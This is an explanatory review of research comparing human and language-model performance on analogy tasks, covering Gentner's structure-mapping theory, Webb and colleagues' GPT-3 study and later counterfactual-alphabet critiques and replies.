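# Human and language-model performance on analogy and higher-order relational reasoning tasks

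## What is an analogy, and what makes a relation higher-order?

An analogy is a match between two situations based on the relations they share, even if the things in them are different. A hydrogen atom is like the solar system because in both a light body circles a heavy one, and the nucleus doesn't have to be yellow like the sun for the comparison to hold. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people find such matches, using word problems, strings of letters, grids of shapes and pairs of short stories. Since 2022, researchers have given the same tests, and many new ones, to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and compared their scores with those of human participants. The models often do well, but researchers disagree about whether that success is general or depends on how closely a problem resembles text in the model's training data.

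An analogy uses a familiar situation, the source (or "base" in older papers), to help explain another, the target. In a near analogy, the two situations share a subject and have similar characters or objects, as when a story about a hawk and a hunter matches one about an eagle and a sportsman. In a far analogy, the subject and the characters or objects differ, as when the same hawk story matches one about two hostile countries and their computers.

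### Objects, relations, and relations between relations

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) treated a person's knowledge of a situation as a set of objects and predicates that apply to them. An object is anything treated as a whole at a given level of thinking, such as a rabbit, a rabbit's ear or a herd of rabbits. A predicate is a statement with blanks, and whatever fills a blank is an argument. A predicate with one blank is an attribute, such as LARGE(x), and a predicate with two or more is a relation, such as COLLIDE(x, y).

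Relations can then take other relations as arguments. A first-order relation has only objects in its blanks. A second-order relation has at least one first-order relation in them, a third-order relation has at least one second-order relation, and so on up. Gentner's example is a collision that makes one thing strike another:

`CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)]`

COLLIDE and STRIKE are first-order relations, which hold between things. CAUSE is second-order because it holds between the collision and the strike. Relations of the second order and above are called higher-order. The current debate started with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared GPT-3 with students. Webb and colleagues use "higher-order" in the same sense and are most interested in cause.

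The wording of a sentence doesn't determine which of these labels applies. LARGE(x) implicitly compares x with a typical thing of its kind, so it could also be written as a relation, LARGER THAN(x, typical x). Logic also allows any three-place relation to be rewritten as a one-place predicate. Gentner replied that the notation has to follow how people think about a situation, even where logic permits alternatives. That seems fair, but it makes the order of a relation partly a claim about how someone mentally represents the situation, and how language models represent it is itself in dispute.

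### How structure-mapping works

Structure-mapping theory is Gentner's account of what people carry over from source to target. The objects of the source pair up with objects of the target. Attributes then drop out, relations carry across with the paired objects substituted, and where there are more relations than anyone could want, the ones that hang together in a system win. If b1, b2 and b3 are objects in the source and t1, t2 and t3 their partners in the target, the rules look like this:

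```
LARGE(b1)                      ->  (dropped)
R(b1, b2)                      ->  R(t1, t2)
CAUSE[R(b1, b2), S(b2, b3)]    ->  CAUSE[R(t1, t2), S(t2, t3)]
```

Gentner allowed that people may use the matching relations to work out which objects go together, instead of pairing the objects first, as long as they settle the pairs before they finish.

Gentner and Markman (1997) state two conditions that keep the mapping consistent, one of which the 1983 paper mentions only in a footnote. One-to-one correspondence means that each element on one side matches at most one element on the other. Parallel connectivity means that when two relations match, their arguments must match as well. In the 1997 paper's example, the proportion 1:3::3:9, the right pairing is 1 with 3 and 3 with 9. Matching the two 3s because they are the same number would lose the shared ratio, since the first 3 is the larger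 member of its pair and the second is the smaller.

The preference for connected systems, which Gentner called systematicity, matters most. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. These two relations have the same form, yet people carry only the first over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner's explanation is that mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a web of relations with distance, attraction and revolution. If the planet were heavier than the sun, for example, the sun would have to circle the planet. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of physics, because it depends only on the form of the representation. It favors a relation that sits under a higher-order relation, along with others that also match, over a relation that stands alone.

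People tend to rate inferences between stories as sounder when the stories share relational structure. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, wrote 18 sets of short stories and asked 30 students how well conclusions from one story would hold for another. Pairs with the same causal structure but different characters averaged 4.40 on a five-point scale, against 2.80 for pairs with similar characters and events but different causes. The instructions had warned the students against relying on superficial resemblances, which may have biased the result. The researchers rewrote the instructions for the next experiment to address this, and the pattern held across their studies.

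Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry, that there is now general agreement that mapping works in roughly this way, though she founded the theory herself. Keith Holyoak, one of the three psychologists who tested GPT-3, started from a different definition of analogy, similarity with respect to a goal. He and a colleague have also argued that causal analogies need their own processes. Despite these differences, Holyoak's group used Gentner's stories to test GPT-3.

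### The teacher and the sailor

One of those story sets shows the whole idea in a few lines, and Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, reprint it. In the source story a teacher, Mrs. Jackson, wants a raise. The principal announces a 20 percent raise for himself and says there isn't enough money for the teachers. She is so angry that she decides to take revenge, and the next day she sets fire to his office. Then she goes to a bar and gets drunk. (That last detail has no counterpart in the other stories. Gentner and her colleagues ended each source story with a loose sentence of this kind to check what people really remembered.)

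Two stories are candidates for the target. In the true analogy, a sailor named McGhee wants a few days on land. The captain announces a vacation for himself and says everyone else must stay on the ship, so McGhee blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the false analogy, McGhee also wants a few days on land, but he grows impatient and tries to blow up the cabin. The captain then announces his vacation, and everyone else has to stay aboard to repair the ship.

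Cut down to their bones, the three stories are:

```
Teacher:         CAUSE[REFUSE(principal, teacher), ATTACK(teacher, office)]
Sailor, true:    CAUSE[REFUSE(captain, sailor), ATTACK(sailor, cabin)]
Sailor, false:   CAUSE[ATTACK(sailor, cabin), REFUSE(captain, sailor)]
```

ATTACK has to cover both gasoline and dynamite, because the theory asks that matching relations be the same relation at some level of description.

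Suppose the principal corresponds to the captain, the teacher to the sailor, and the office to the cabin. REFUSE(principal, teacher) then becomes REFUSE(captain, sailor), and ATTACK(teacher, office) becomes ATTACK(sailor, cabin). Both sailor stories contain both events, so counting shared events can't distinguish the true analogy from the false one. The stories differ in which event fills each blank of CAUSE. In the true analogy, the refusal fills the first blank and the attack fills the second, as in the teacher's story. In the false one, the order is reversed, so matching CAUSE with CAUSE also requires matching a refusal with an attack, which breaks parallel connectivity.

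Two stories can both contain causes without being analogous. In an example from Gentner and colleagues, "A causes B, B causes C" is analogous to "x causes y, y causes z" but not to "x causes y, z causes x". On its own, the last of these is also a chain of two causes, from z through x to y. It isn't analogous because the events are already matched (A with x, B with y, C with z), and its causes connect the wrong events.

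A solver could choose correctly in this example without understanding what caused what, a weakness that matters for later results. The order of telling changes along with the causes, since the refusal comes before the attack in the true analogy and after it in the false one. A solver could therefore rely on the sequence of events, or just on the word "revenge", which appears in the teacher's story and the true analogy but not in the false one.

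### The other meaning of "higher-order"

In some of the literature "higher-order" means something else, namely that a relation binds many things at once. The two properties are independent, as variations on the sailor's story show:

| Relation | Order | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| REFUSE(captain, sailor) | first | 2 |
| GIVE(captain, sailor, money) | first | 3 |
| CAUSE[REFUSE(captain, sailor), ATTACK(sailor, cabin)] | second | 2 |

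GIVE has more arguments than CAUSE, but they are all people or things, so it stays in the first order.

Relational complexity is a clearer name for the number of things a relation connects. Graeme Halford, William Wilson and Steven Phillips set it out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998) as a measure of how much a person's working memory can process in parallel. A unary relation has one argument and one source of variation, a binary relation has two of each, and so on. In *Relational processing in higher cognition*, they reserve "higher-order" for relations that have lower-order relations as arguments, as Gentner does.

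Research on language models has adopted this count. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent things a solver must consider at once to apply a relation, and illustrates it with grids that have one missing cell. The complexity is 1 if the solver only has to find a shape identical to a template, 2 if two known cells in a row determine the third, and 4 if the missing cell must fit both its row and its column, since the solver then needs two known cells in each direction.

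Other papers blur the terms. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026), a study of the internal states of language models, uses "higher-order tuple binding" to mean relations with three to six arguments. Trouble with one kind of difficulty is weak evidence about how a model handles the other. For example, a model might lose track of a rule that relates nine numbers but still follow a revenge plot well.

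### Why analogy stands in for reasoning about new problems

People who have no practised method for a problem can borrow structure from something they understand better. Johannes Kepler did this when he proposed that a power from the sun moves the planets. The objection was that such a power would have to act across empty space. Gentner and Markman describe how he answered with an analogy to light, which also passes undetected between the lamp and the thing it falls on. He then inferred from the analogy that the power should weaken with distance as light does, because it spreads over a larger area. Such inferences are guesses, and each needs its own check. Kepler asked whether the sun's power could be eclipsed like its light, decided it could not, and concluded that the two were different things.

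Webb and colleagues call analogy tests uniquely effective measures of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about novel problems, and note that people who do well on verbal analogies tend to do well on spatial and mathematical ones. They take GPT-3's success with number puzzles as evidence that it has core capabilities underlying analogy. That inference is open to challenge because the correlations come from people, and a system that learned from far more text than anyone could read might be strong on one kind of analogy and weak on another.

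Most of the tests also leave out a step that people find hard, which is thinking of the analogy unprompted. In experiments by Mary Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the flesh around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. Gentner and colleagues recount that about 10 percent of people found it unaided, about 30 percent after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort, and about 75 percent once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So roughly 45 percent of people could use the analogy but did not think of it without the hint. A test that prints both stories side by side measures only the ability to use the analogy.

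### Language models and their scores

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens and later trained its successors to follow instructions. Experimenters test such a model by typing in a problem and reading its response. A reasoning model is further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and many have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much of this they do.

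Solving a task zero-shot means solving it without worked examples or training on that task. It is hard to rule out training when the material is already public. The 18 story sets are in a downloadable inventory, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Puzzles that researchers newly generate are less likely to have this problem.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, which is the score a solver would get by guessing. Chance is 50 percent with two answers to choose from, 20 percent with five, and close to zero when the solver has to produce the answer from scratch. Webb and colleagues let people and GPT-3 answer that both target stories were equally good, so guessing among the three replies would have scored about 33 percent. To be cautious, they tested against 50 percent instead.

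The human baseline is the average score of the particular people who took part. For the 18 stories, they were 54 undergraduates who received course credit, and Inani and colleagues report an average of 84.7 percent. Fifteen of the 54 made no mistakes, so a model can beat the average and still score lower than many of the students.

The test is also small, with only 18 stories. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true score about 95 times in 100. A model that gets 14 of the 18 stories right scores 78 percent, with an interval from roughly 55 to 91 percent. That interval barely rules out guessing by coin toss and is far too wide to distinguish the model from the students. Repeating the same problems helps only to a limited extent. Inani and colleagues gave each model every problem 100 times, which produces 1,800 answers per model and a steady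 figure for those particular stories, but another 18 stories might have given a different result.

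## How did GPT-3 compare with students when first tested on the same problems?

Webb and colleagues posted their study in December 2022, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it the following July. They gave the same problems to students at their own university, UCLA, and to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings of its answers. They did not train the model on the problems. The study's design has held up better than the model's scores, which are mainly of historical interest because the model is now several generations old.

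The study used four kinds of task: grids of digits, strings of letters, four-term word analogies and the short stories by Gentner and her colleagues. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the word analogies, but the students clearly beat it on the stories. The boldest claims are based on the digit and letter problems, because these problems were written by the psychologists themselves and can't have been in GPT-3's training data.

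### Digit matrices

This task was based on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a picture test that many psychologists regard as one of the best measures of fluid intelligence. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell missing. The solver must work out the rules governing the rows or columns and use them to fill the gap. GPT-3 couldn't process images, so the researchers kept the rules and replaced the shapes with digits.

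Most of the problems use three rules, alone or in combination. Under a constant rule, the same digit appears all the way along a row or column. Under a distribution-of-three rule, every row or column contains the same three digits in a different order. Under a progression rule, the digits go up or down in steps of one or two. When a problem has several rules, each governs one position within the cells. This made-up example has two:

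```
[4 9]  [2 7]  [3 1]
[5 7]  [3 1]  [4 9]
[6 1]  [4 9]  [ ? ]
```

The left-hand digits rise by one down each column (4, 5, 6, then 2, 3, 4), so the last column is 3, 4, 5 and the missing left-hand digit is 5. The right-hand digits in the first row are 9, 7 and 1, and the same three appear in a different order in the second. The third row already has 1 and 9, so the missing right-hand digit is 7 and the answer is 5 7.

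A correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver found. The left-hand digits in this grid also go down by two and then up by one along each row, which gives the same 5.

The remaining problems use logic rules, which treat each cell as a set of digits. In an OR problem, one row or column contains everything that appears in either of the other two:

```
[   2 ]  [  2 6  ]  [ 6   ]
[ 5 2 ]  [5 2 6 1]  [ 6 1 ]
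[ 5   ]  [5     1]  [  ?  ]
```

Here the middle column combines the left and right columns, so the missing digit is 1. An AND rule keeps only the digits that the other two cells share, and an XOR rule keeps those that appear in only one of them. In some problems matching digits line up within the cells, as they do here, and in others the researchers scrambled their positions.

Forty students each solved 32 problems, one of every subtype. Three more took part, but the researchers excluded them for getting nearly everything wrong in an apparently random way. For each problem, the students first wrote an answer and then picked one from eight choices. GPT-3 received 40 problems of every subtype, so the students and the model each produced 1,280 written answers. The students had instructions and a simple example, while GPT-3 had only the grid, typed out as text and ending in an open bracket for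 it to continue. For multiple choice, the researchers used the option to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as a continuation.

GPT-3 did better on average than the students on every type of problem. The paper reports the difference as an odds ratio, which is GPT-3's odds of success divided by the students'. The odds of success are the chance of getting a problem right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. The odds ratio was 1.88 for written answers (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91) and 6.27 for multiple choice (3.28 to 11.99). If students solved a problem 60 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.88 would put GPT-3 at about 74 percent, and 6.27 would put it at about 90 percent.

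Government Technology's *UCLA Tests Whether ChatGPT Is Smarter Than College Students* reported simpler figures, with average scores of about 80 percent for GPT-3 and just under 60 percent for the students. The headline names the wrong model, since ChatGPT was a separate release. The students' scores varied widely. Some students outscored GPT-3, and the best one answered every problem correctly.

For people, a grid of digits seems to test the same thing as a grid of shapes. The students' error rates were very similar to those of 80 people who had taken the picture version in an earlier study, and both groups found the same types of problem hard. This is good evidence about human solvers, but it can't show that the digits make the same demands on a language model.

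Scrambling the positions of the digits in logic problems hurt GPT-3 much more than it hurt the students. It cut the students' odds of success roughly in half (an odds ratio of 0.52) and GPT-3's by about 94 percent (0.06). Progression rules and a greater variety of rules also lowered GPT-3's performance more than the students'. Part of the contrast may be statistical, because pooling students of very different ability pulls an odds ratio toward 1, while GPT-3 is a single solver. Even so, GPT-3 often failed on scrambled problems whose rules it could apply when the digits lined up.

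In a second experiment, 47 new students and GPT-3 worked through the problems in order of difficulty, from one rule to five. GPT-3's input included the earlier problems and the answers it had chosen. Both did almost as well with five rules as with one. In the first experiment, where students saw the problems in random order, scores had dropped between one rule and three.

The fixed order also did some harm. Progression problems came right after distribution-of-three problems, and both the students and GPT-3 did worse on them than when they met them cold. The grids can look very alike:

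```
[3]  [5]  [7]
[1]  [3]  [5]
[5]  [7]  [?]
```

The digits rise by two along each row, so the answer is 9. But if the 1 were a 7, this would be a distribution-of-three problem with the answer 3, and a solver who has just done several of those could easily miss the difference.

### Letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell introduced letter-string analogies, which predate language models, to test computer models of analogy. They were most interested in what the problems require when the obvious description fails. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm, because the last letter moves on one place in the alphabet. If the target is iijjkkll, the description "the last letter" no longer works well. The solver has to redescribe the string as four pairs, which psychologists call re-representation, and then change the last pair to get iijjkkmm.

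Webb and colleagues built a new set of problems from six transformations, which are the changes a solver must spot in the source:

| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | abcd → abce |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde |
| Fix a letter that breaks the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
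| Sort the letters | adcbe → abcde |

The easiest problems apply the same transformation to different letters. Harder ones add up to three generalizations, which are ways for the target to differ from the source. With abcd → abce as the source, they look like this:

| Generalization | Target |
|---|---|
| Letters to numbers | 1 2 3 4 |
| Grouping | i i j j k k l l |
| Longer target | i j k l m n o p |
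| Reversed order | l k j i |
| Interleaved distractor | i x j x k x l x |
| Larger interval | i k m o |

One string can combine three of these, as in xlxlxkxkxjxjxixi. To find the sequence i, j, k, l, a solver has to ignore every x, treat each remaining pair of letters as a unit and read the units from right to left.

Some of these problems have more than one sensible answer. For lkji, a solver who reads the string backwards will change the l to an m and answer mkji. Someone who reads it forwards might notice that the letters now run down the alphabet and move the last one a step further down, answering lkjh. A low score on reversed strings could therefore be partly due to good analogies being marked wrong.

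Fifty-seven students attempted 24 of these problems each, and GPT-3 attempted 300 at each level, from zero to three generalizations. GPT-3 again did better than the students (odds ratio 1.76, interval 1.34 to 2.31). Most of that lead came from the problems with no generalizations. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of success roughly in half (0.51) and the students' by about a third (0.66). GPT-3's advantage was therefore clearest on problems that required the least re-representation, the ability letter strings are supposed to test.

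The researchers also tried targets that weren't letters. For example, if abc becomes abd, "cold, cool, warm" should become "cold, cool, hot", because the alphabetical step corresponds to a step up in temperature. Other problems used playing cards, coins, units of time and a scale from love to hate. GPT-3 did well on these too, though its performance varied more across the transformations. The researchers concluded that it had an abstract notion of one thing following another that it could apply across domains. But short sequences like these are common in ordinary text, so the results are weaker evidence of flexibility than they may seem.

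GPT-3's performance depended on how the problem was presented. In the main test, the letters appeared in brackets beneath the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:". GPT-3 did worse without that line, and also when the problem was written as an ordinary sentence beginning with "If", but in both cases it stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average. The odds ratio of 1.76 applies only to the main test's format, which was the best of the three for GPT-3.

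### The tumour and the gumballs

In all these tasks the solver can see both halves of the analogy. To test whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem, the researchers used the tumour problem from Holyoak's earlier work. The solution is to make several weak rays converge on the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that a large force would set off an explosion but small groups can pass. The general splits his army into small groups and sends one down each road to meet at the fortress.

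GPT-3 got the problem under four conditions, and the 1980 experiments include a human group for each:

| What the solver read first | Students who found the converging rays | Did GPT-3 find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% of 50 | No |
| The general's story, no hint | 41% of 17 | Yes |
| The general's story and two unrelated ones, no hint | 20% of 15 | No |
| The same three stories, with a hint | 92% of 12 | Yes |

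Without a story, GPT-3 recommended brachytherapy, a real treatment in which doctors place a radioactive source in or near the tumour. After the general's story, it suggested splitting the rays and sending them along different paths. When asked, it also matched the general with the doctor, the dictator with the tumour and the army with the rays.

When the general's story was placed between two unrelated stories, one about two wine merchants and the other about twins who played pranks, GPT-3 again proposed brachytherapy. Given the 1980 experiment's hint that one of the earlier stories might help, it returned to the converging-rays solution and cited the general in the second story.

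GPT-3's results are strikingly similar to the students', but the human figures in the table are rates, some from very small groups, while Webb and colleagues show a single GPT-3 session for each condition. The tests with distractor stories also differed. The students had memorized the stories in what they thought was a separate recall experiment, so they had to remember the right one. GPT-3 had all three stories in its input, directly above the problem, and still didn't use the right one.

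Two results suggest that GPT-3 didn't simply remember the answer from its training data, though the worry is reasonable because it could name the year and journal of the 1980 paper. A model that had memorized the solution should have been able to give it without a story, and GPT-3 didn't. GPT-3 also found the converging rays after two less famous stories, in which a lab assistant repairs an expensive lightbulb with lasers or with ultrasound.

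Gick and Holyoak also used a version of the general's story that GPT-3 wasn't given. The general splits his army the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see, with nothing to attack and no mines. Only 49 percent of students found the converging rays after the parade story, even with a hint, compared with 76 percent after the original. Both stories contained the same solution, so the similarity between the original story's problem and the ray problem must have given students some help. Testing GPT-3 on both stories would have helped show whether it also used that similarity or just copied "divide and converge" from the nearest text.

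The other problem came from research with children. Holyoak, Junn and Billman (1984), in *Development of Analogical Problem-Solving Skill*, tested preschoolers and fifth and sixth graders. A child sitting at a table has to move gumballs from a bowl within reach to an empty bowl farther away without getting up. The tools include a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard, a cardboard tube, string and tape. The child first hears a story about a genie who needs to move his jewels from one bottle to another. In one version, the genie uses a magic staff to pull the new bottle closer, and children who hear it most often use the cane to pull the empty bowl closer. In the other, he rolls his magic carpet into a tube, and children most often roll up the posterboard, even though there is already a cardboard tube on the table.

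GPT-3 mostly produced elaborate solutions that made no sense. Without a story, it proposed taping posterboard to the tube, tying the tube to the cane and pulling everything toward the person, which was supposed to move the gumballs into the empty bowl. The staff story didn't help, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the tube in half, rejoining the halves and making a rope out of posterboard. The carpet story worked better, and GPT-3 proposed rolling the posterboard into a tube between the bowls, although its solution also involved cutting the sheet in two first and using the cane to push the gumballs through.

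Webb and colleagues attributed the failure to poor physical reasoning rather than the analogy, because GPT-3 could identify the main correspondences when asked. It matched the bottles with the bowls and the jewels with the gumballs. But they report in their supplement that it paired the magic staff with "the rope and walking cane" rather than the cane alone. A solver needs the match between the staff and the cane to think of pulling the bowl closer, so GPT-3's mapping was incomplete, though physical reasoning was clearly a problem too. The children also had an advantage because they could see and handle the objects.

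### What the psychologists concluded

They concluded that GPT-3 had "a very general capacity" to find relational patterns and extend them to new problems without training. They called the results "extremely surprising", because many researchers had thought neural networks could do well on a narrow task but couldn't generalize to new problems as people do.

One limit the researchers acknowledged is that the digit matrices leave out part of what a picture test requires. In a picture test, a person has to separate the shapes from the background and notice which features matter, such as size but not shading. In the digit version, every element is already a separate symbol in a fixed place. The result therefore covers finding rules among symbols, and leaves open whether a system could find the symbols in the first place.

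GPT-3 also differed from people in memory. It kept no record of particular past events. It could use the general's story while the story was in its input, but it went back to its old answer once the input was cleared. People can search their own past for something similar. One student in 1980 said the tumour problem had reminded him of an advertisement about repairing expensive lightbulbs with lasers from several angles. Nobody in the experiment had mentioned lightbulbs, but he had also noticed the parallel with the general, so it isn't certain which one gave him the idea. None of the tests of GPT-3 required a search of past experience.

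The word "general" is harder to defend, partly because of results in the study's supplement for three earlier versions of GPT-3. One of them, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on computer code, did well on digit matrices and letter strings but scored close to chance on word analogies. The original GPT-3, without the code training, did relatively well on word analogies. So skills that tend to go together in people did not go together in these models, which weakens the case that success on digit matrices indicates a general ability. The researchers thought the code training probably explained the good scores on digits and letters, since code is also made of simple characters in regular patterns.

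The later version had both skills, so it may still have been a good general problem solver. But although the letter strings were new to GPT-3, nearly all of them relied on the usual order of the alphabet, which was very common in its training data. Critics soon responded with problems that changed that order.

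## Does the models' success survive unfamiliar alphabets and layouts?

GPT-3's scores on the ordinary alphabet can't show whether it worked out the rules or relied on a very familiar letter order. Starting in 2023, several research groups shuffled the alphabet, replaced letters with symbols or moved the gap in the digit grids, and tested both people and models.

### How a counterfactual task works

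A counterfactual task is a version of a familiar problem with one convention changed. It calls for the same reasoning as the original but is unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. A solver with a general ability should do about equally well on both versions, while one that depends on resemblance to its training data should do much worse on the new one. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) applied the method to letter strings.

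The new version might also be harder, so people have to take both tests too. If the human average falls by 5 points and a model's score falls by 40, the 5 points are an estimate of the added difficulty. Unfamiliarity is the obvious explanation for the other 35, but the new version might also require a separate skill, such as counting, that people have and the model lacks. Most of the dispute is about whether it requires such a skill.

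Here is a problem in a shuffled alphabet:

```
Alphabet:  xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

qahv  ->  qahm
kwbf  ->  ?
```

The first three letters of the source stay the same and v becomes m. In this alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the last letter has moved forward two places. f is followed by z and then t, so the same change turns kwbf into kwbt.

Wrong answers can show how a solver went wrong. A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will move f on two places to h and answer kwbh. Someone who assumes the usual single step will answer kwbz. Copying the new letter across gives kwbm, which follows a rule ("replace the last letter with m") but which most people would find a poor analogy.

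### Shuffled letters and invented symbols

This alphabet comes from *Response* (Hodel and West, 2024; first posted in 2023), a critique of the GPT-3 study. Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet used in the original problems and increased the interval between letters from one place to two. In problems about extending a string or changing its first or last letter, only the new letter jumps two places. In the other three problem types, the whole string runs in steps of two.

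Hodel and West gave 121 students at the University of Washington 18 problems each: six originals, six with the larger interval and six with both changes. The students did about equally well on all three sets. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as people only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the string.

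Taylor Webb, first author of the GPT-3 study, saw GPT-3's results before Hodel and West tested any people. He expected people to find the changed problems much harder too, but these students did not.

The experiment is a weaker test of unfamiliarity because the larger interval hurt GPT-3 on most problem types even in the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West also tested GPT-3 on single steps in the new alphabet, to check whether it could work with that alphabet at all. GPT-3 kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on every problem type except predecessor, and they accepted this as a pass. That standard is lenient, since a model could lose two-thirds of its correct answers and still meet it.

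Lewis and Mitchell altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and leaving the rest in place, making seven alphabets for each number. They also made alphabets of non-letter symbols, two with ten symbols and seven with fifteen. The first version of their study tested 136 people on the simplest problems, those with no generalizations. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) expanded the experiment to 263 people and added the harder problems from the GPT-3 study. The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), has a narrower title that fits the evidence better, because OpenAI made all three models tested.

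Their comprehension checks were stricter. They printed an alphabet and asked for the letter just after or just before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly 97 percent of the time when a letter was out of its usual place. GPT-3 was correct 82 percent of the time on the next letter when the pair included a moved letter, and OpenAI withdrew the model before they could test it on previous letters. GPT-3.5 was weaker at naming the previous letter, with 75 percent correct on moved letters.

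The models did much worse on the analogies. Averaged over all the alphabets, the percentages correct were:

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

These averages include the ordinary alphabet, where Lewis and Mitchell's participants already beat all three models on the simplest problems, which the UCLA students in the original study had not done. So unfamiliar alphabets don't explain part of the 30-point gap between people and GPT-4 in the top row. The effect of unfamiliarity shows in how scores changed between alphabets. On the simplest problems, people scored about the same in every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled alphabets and much worse still with symbols.

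The gap shrinks to 6.5 points for GPT-4 at three generalizations, but only because people fail these problems too. When a solver gets most of the ordinary problems wrong, a new alphabet can't lower the score much, so the hard problems are weak evidence about robustness either way. The near tie between people and GPT-3 at one generalization is also misleading. More than a quarter of the human answers in that comparison were to symbol problems, which people found very hard. GPT-3 has no answers to these problems because it was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran them. The symbol problems are also an exception to the claim that people cope easily with new alphabets, since people did so only when nothing else about the problem was difficult.

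Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of wrong answers by hand. About 39 percent of the human errors followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, such as replacing the last letter with e because the source had ended in e. The figure was 22 percent for GPT-4 and 6 percent for GPT-3. The models also made mistakes that almost no person made, such as using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. This mistake would be expected if the models depended on familiar sequences, but Lewis and Mitchell don't say how often it happened.

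### Moving the gap in a digit matrix

In the original digit matrices the missing cell was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell made one set of problems with the gap in a random position and another with symbols in place of digits. A simple grid with a moved gap might look like this:

```
[6]  [6]  [6]
[9]  [ ]  [9]
[8]  [8]  [8]
```

They recruited 301 people for this experiment, and each solved ten problems of one kind. The percentages correct were:

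| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Gap moved | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Symbols for digits | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat people on the original grids, as GPT-3 had done, but their scores fell by about 33 points when the gap moved. People did slightly better with the moved gap, perhaps because a different group of participants solved those problems. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models to locate the gap in a simple grid. GPT-4 was right for all nine positions and GPT-3.5 for six, so GPT-4's failures, at least, probably don't come from misreading the layout.

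A possible reason is that these models generate text from left to right. When the gap is the last cell, the answer is the natural continuation of the text, but when the gap is in the middle, the model has to read to the end of the grid and then supply something that belongs earlier. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the original format made the task easier for GPT-3 in a way that had nothing to do with finding rules.

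The symbol result shows that the models weren't just relying on facts about particular digits. But the symbols had no order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the progression problems. The remaining rules only require noticing which symbols are the same and which are missing. The models struggled with symbol alphabets on problems that did depend on an order, so the two results are compatible.

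### Did the new alphabets test counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that their critics' shuffled-alphabet problems also test counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and that language models are notoriously bad at counting list items. A model could therefore fail even if its analogical reasoning was sound.

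The researchers tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They gave it problems in Hodel and West's alphabet and compared its performance with that of 99 online participants at an interval of one and 97 others at an interval of two. Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7 percent right, far below the human average. It improved when it could reason in words before answering, but still did significantly worse than people. With code, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

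Two further results support their explanation. When the researchers told the code-writing version not to use code, its score was 22.5 percent, so the code made the difference. They also asked plain GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the alphabet. For intervals between −2 and 2, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, worse than choosing at random among those intervals.

The 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues includes GPT-4's full response to the problem with kwbf. GPT-4 first identified that only the last letter changed. It then wrote a short program to look up the positions of v and m and add the difference between them to the position of f, which gave t. The prompt contained only the alphabet and the problem, with no hint that positions mattered or that code might help.

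"Human level" here is an average of very uneven results. The code-writing version attempted 120 problems, ten of each type at each interval. The preprint lists 52 errors in one set of its answers, so about 57 percent were correct, give or take roughly nine points. GPT-4 made no mistakes at an interval of one when extending a sequence or replacing the last letter with its successor. At an interval of two, it got all ten sequence extensions wrong because it assumed an interval of one and didn't use code to check the source.

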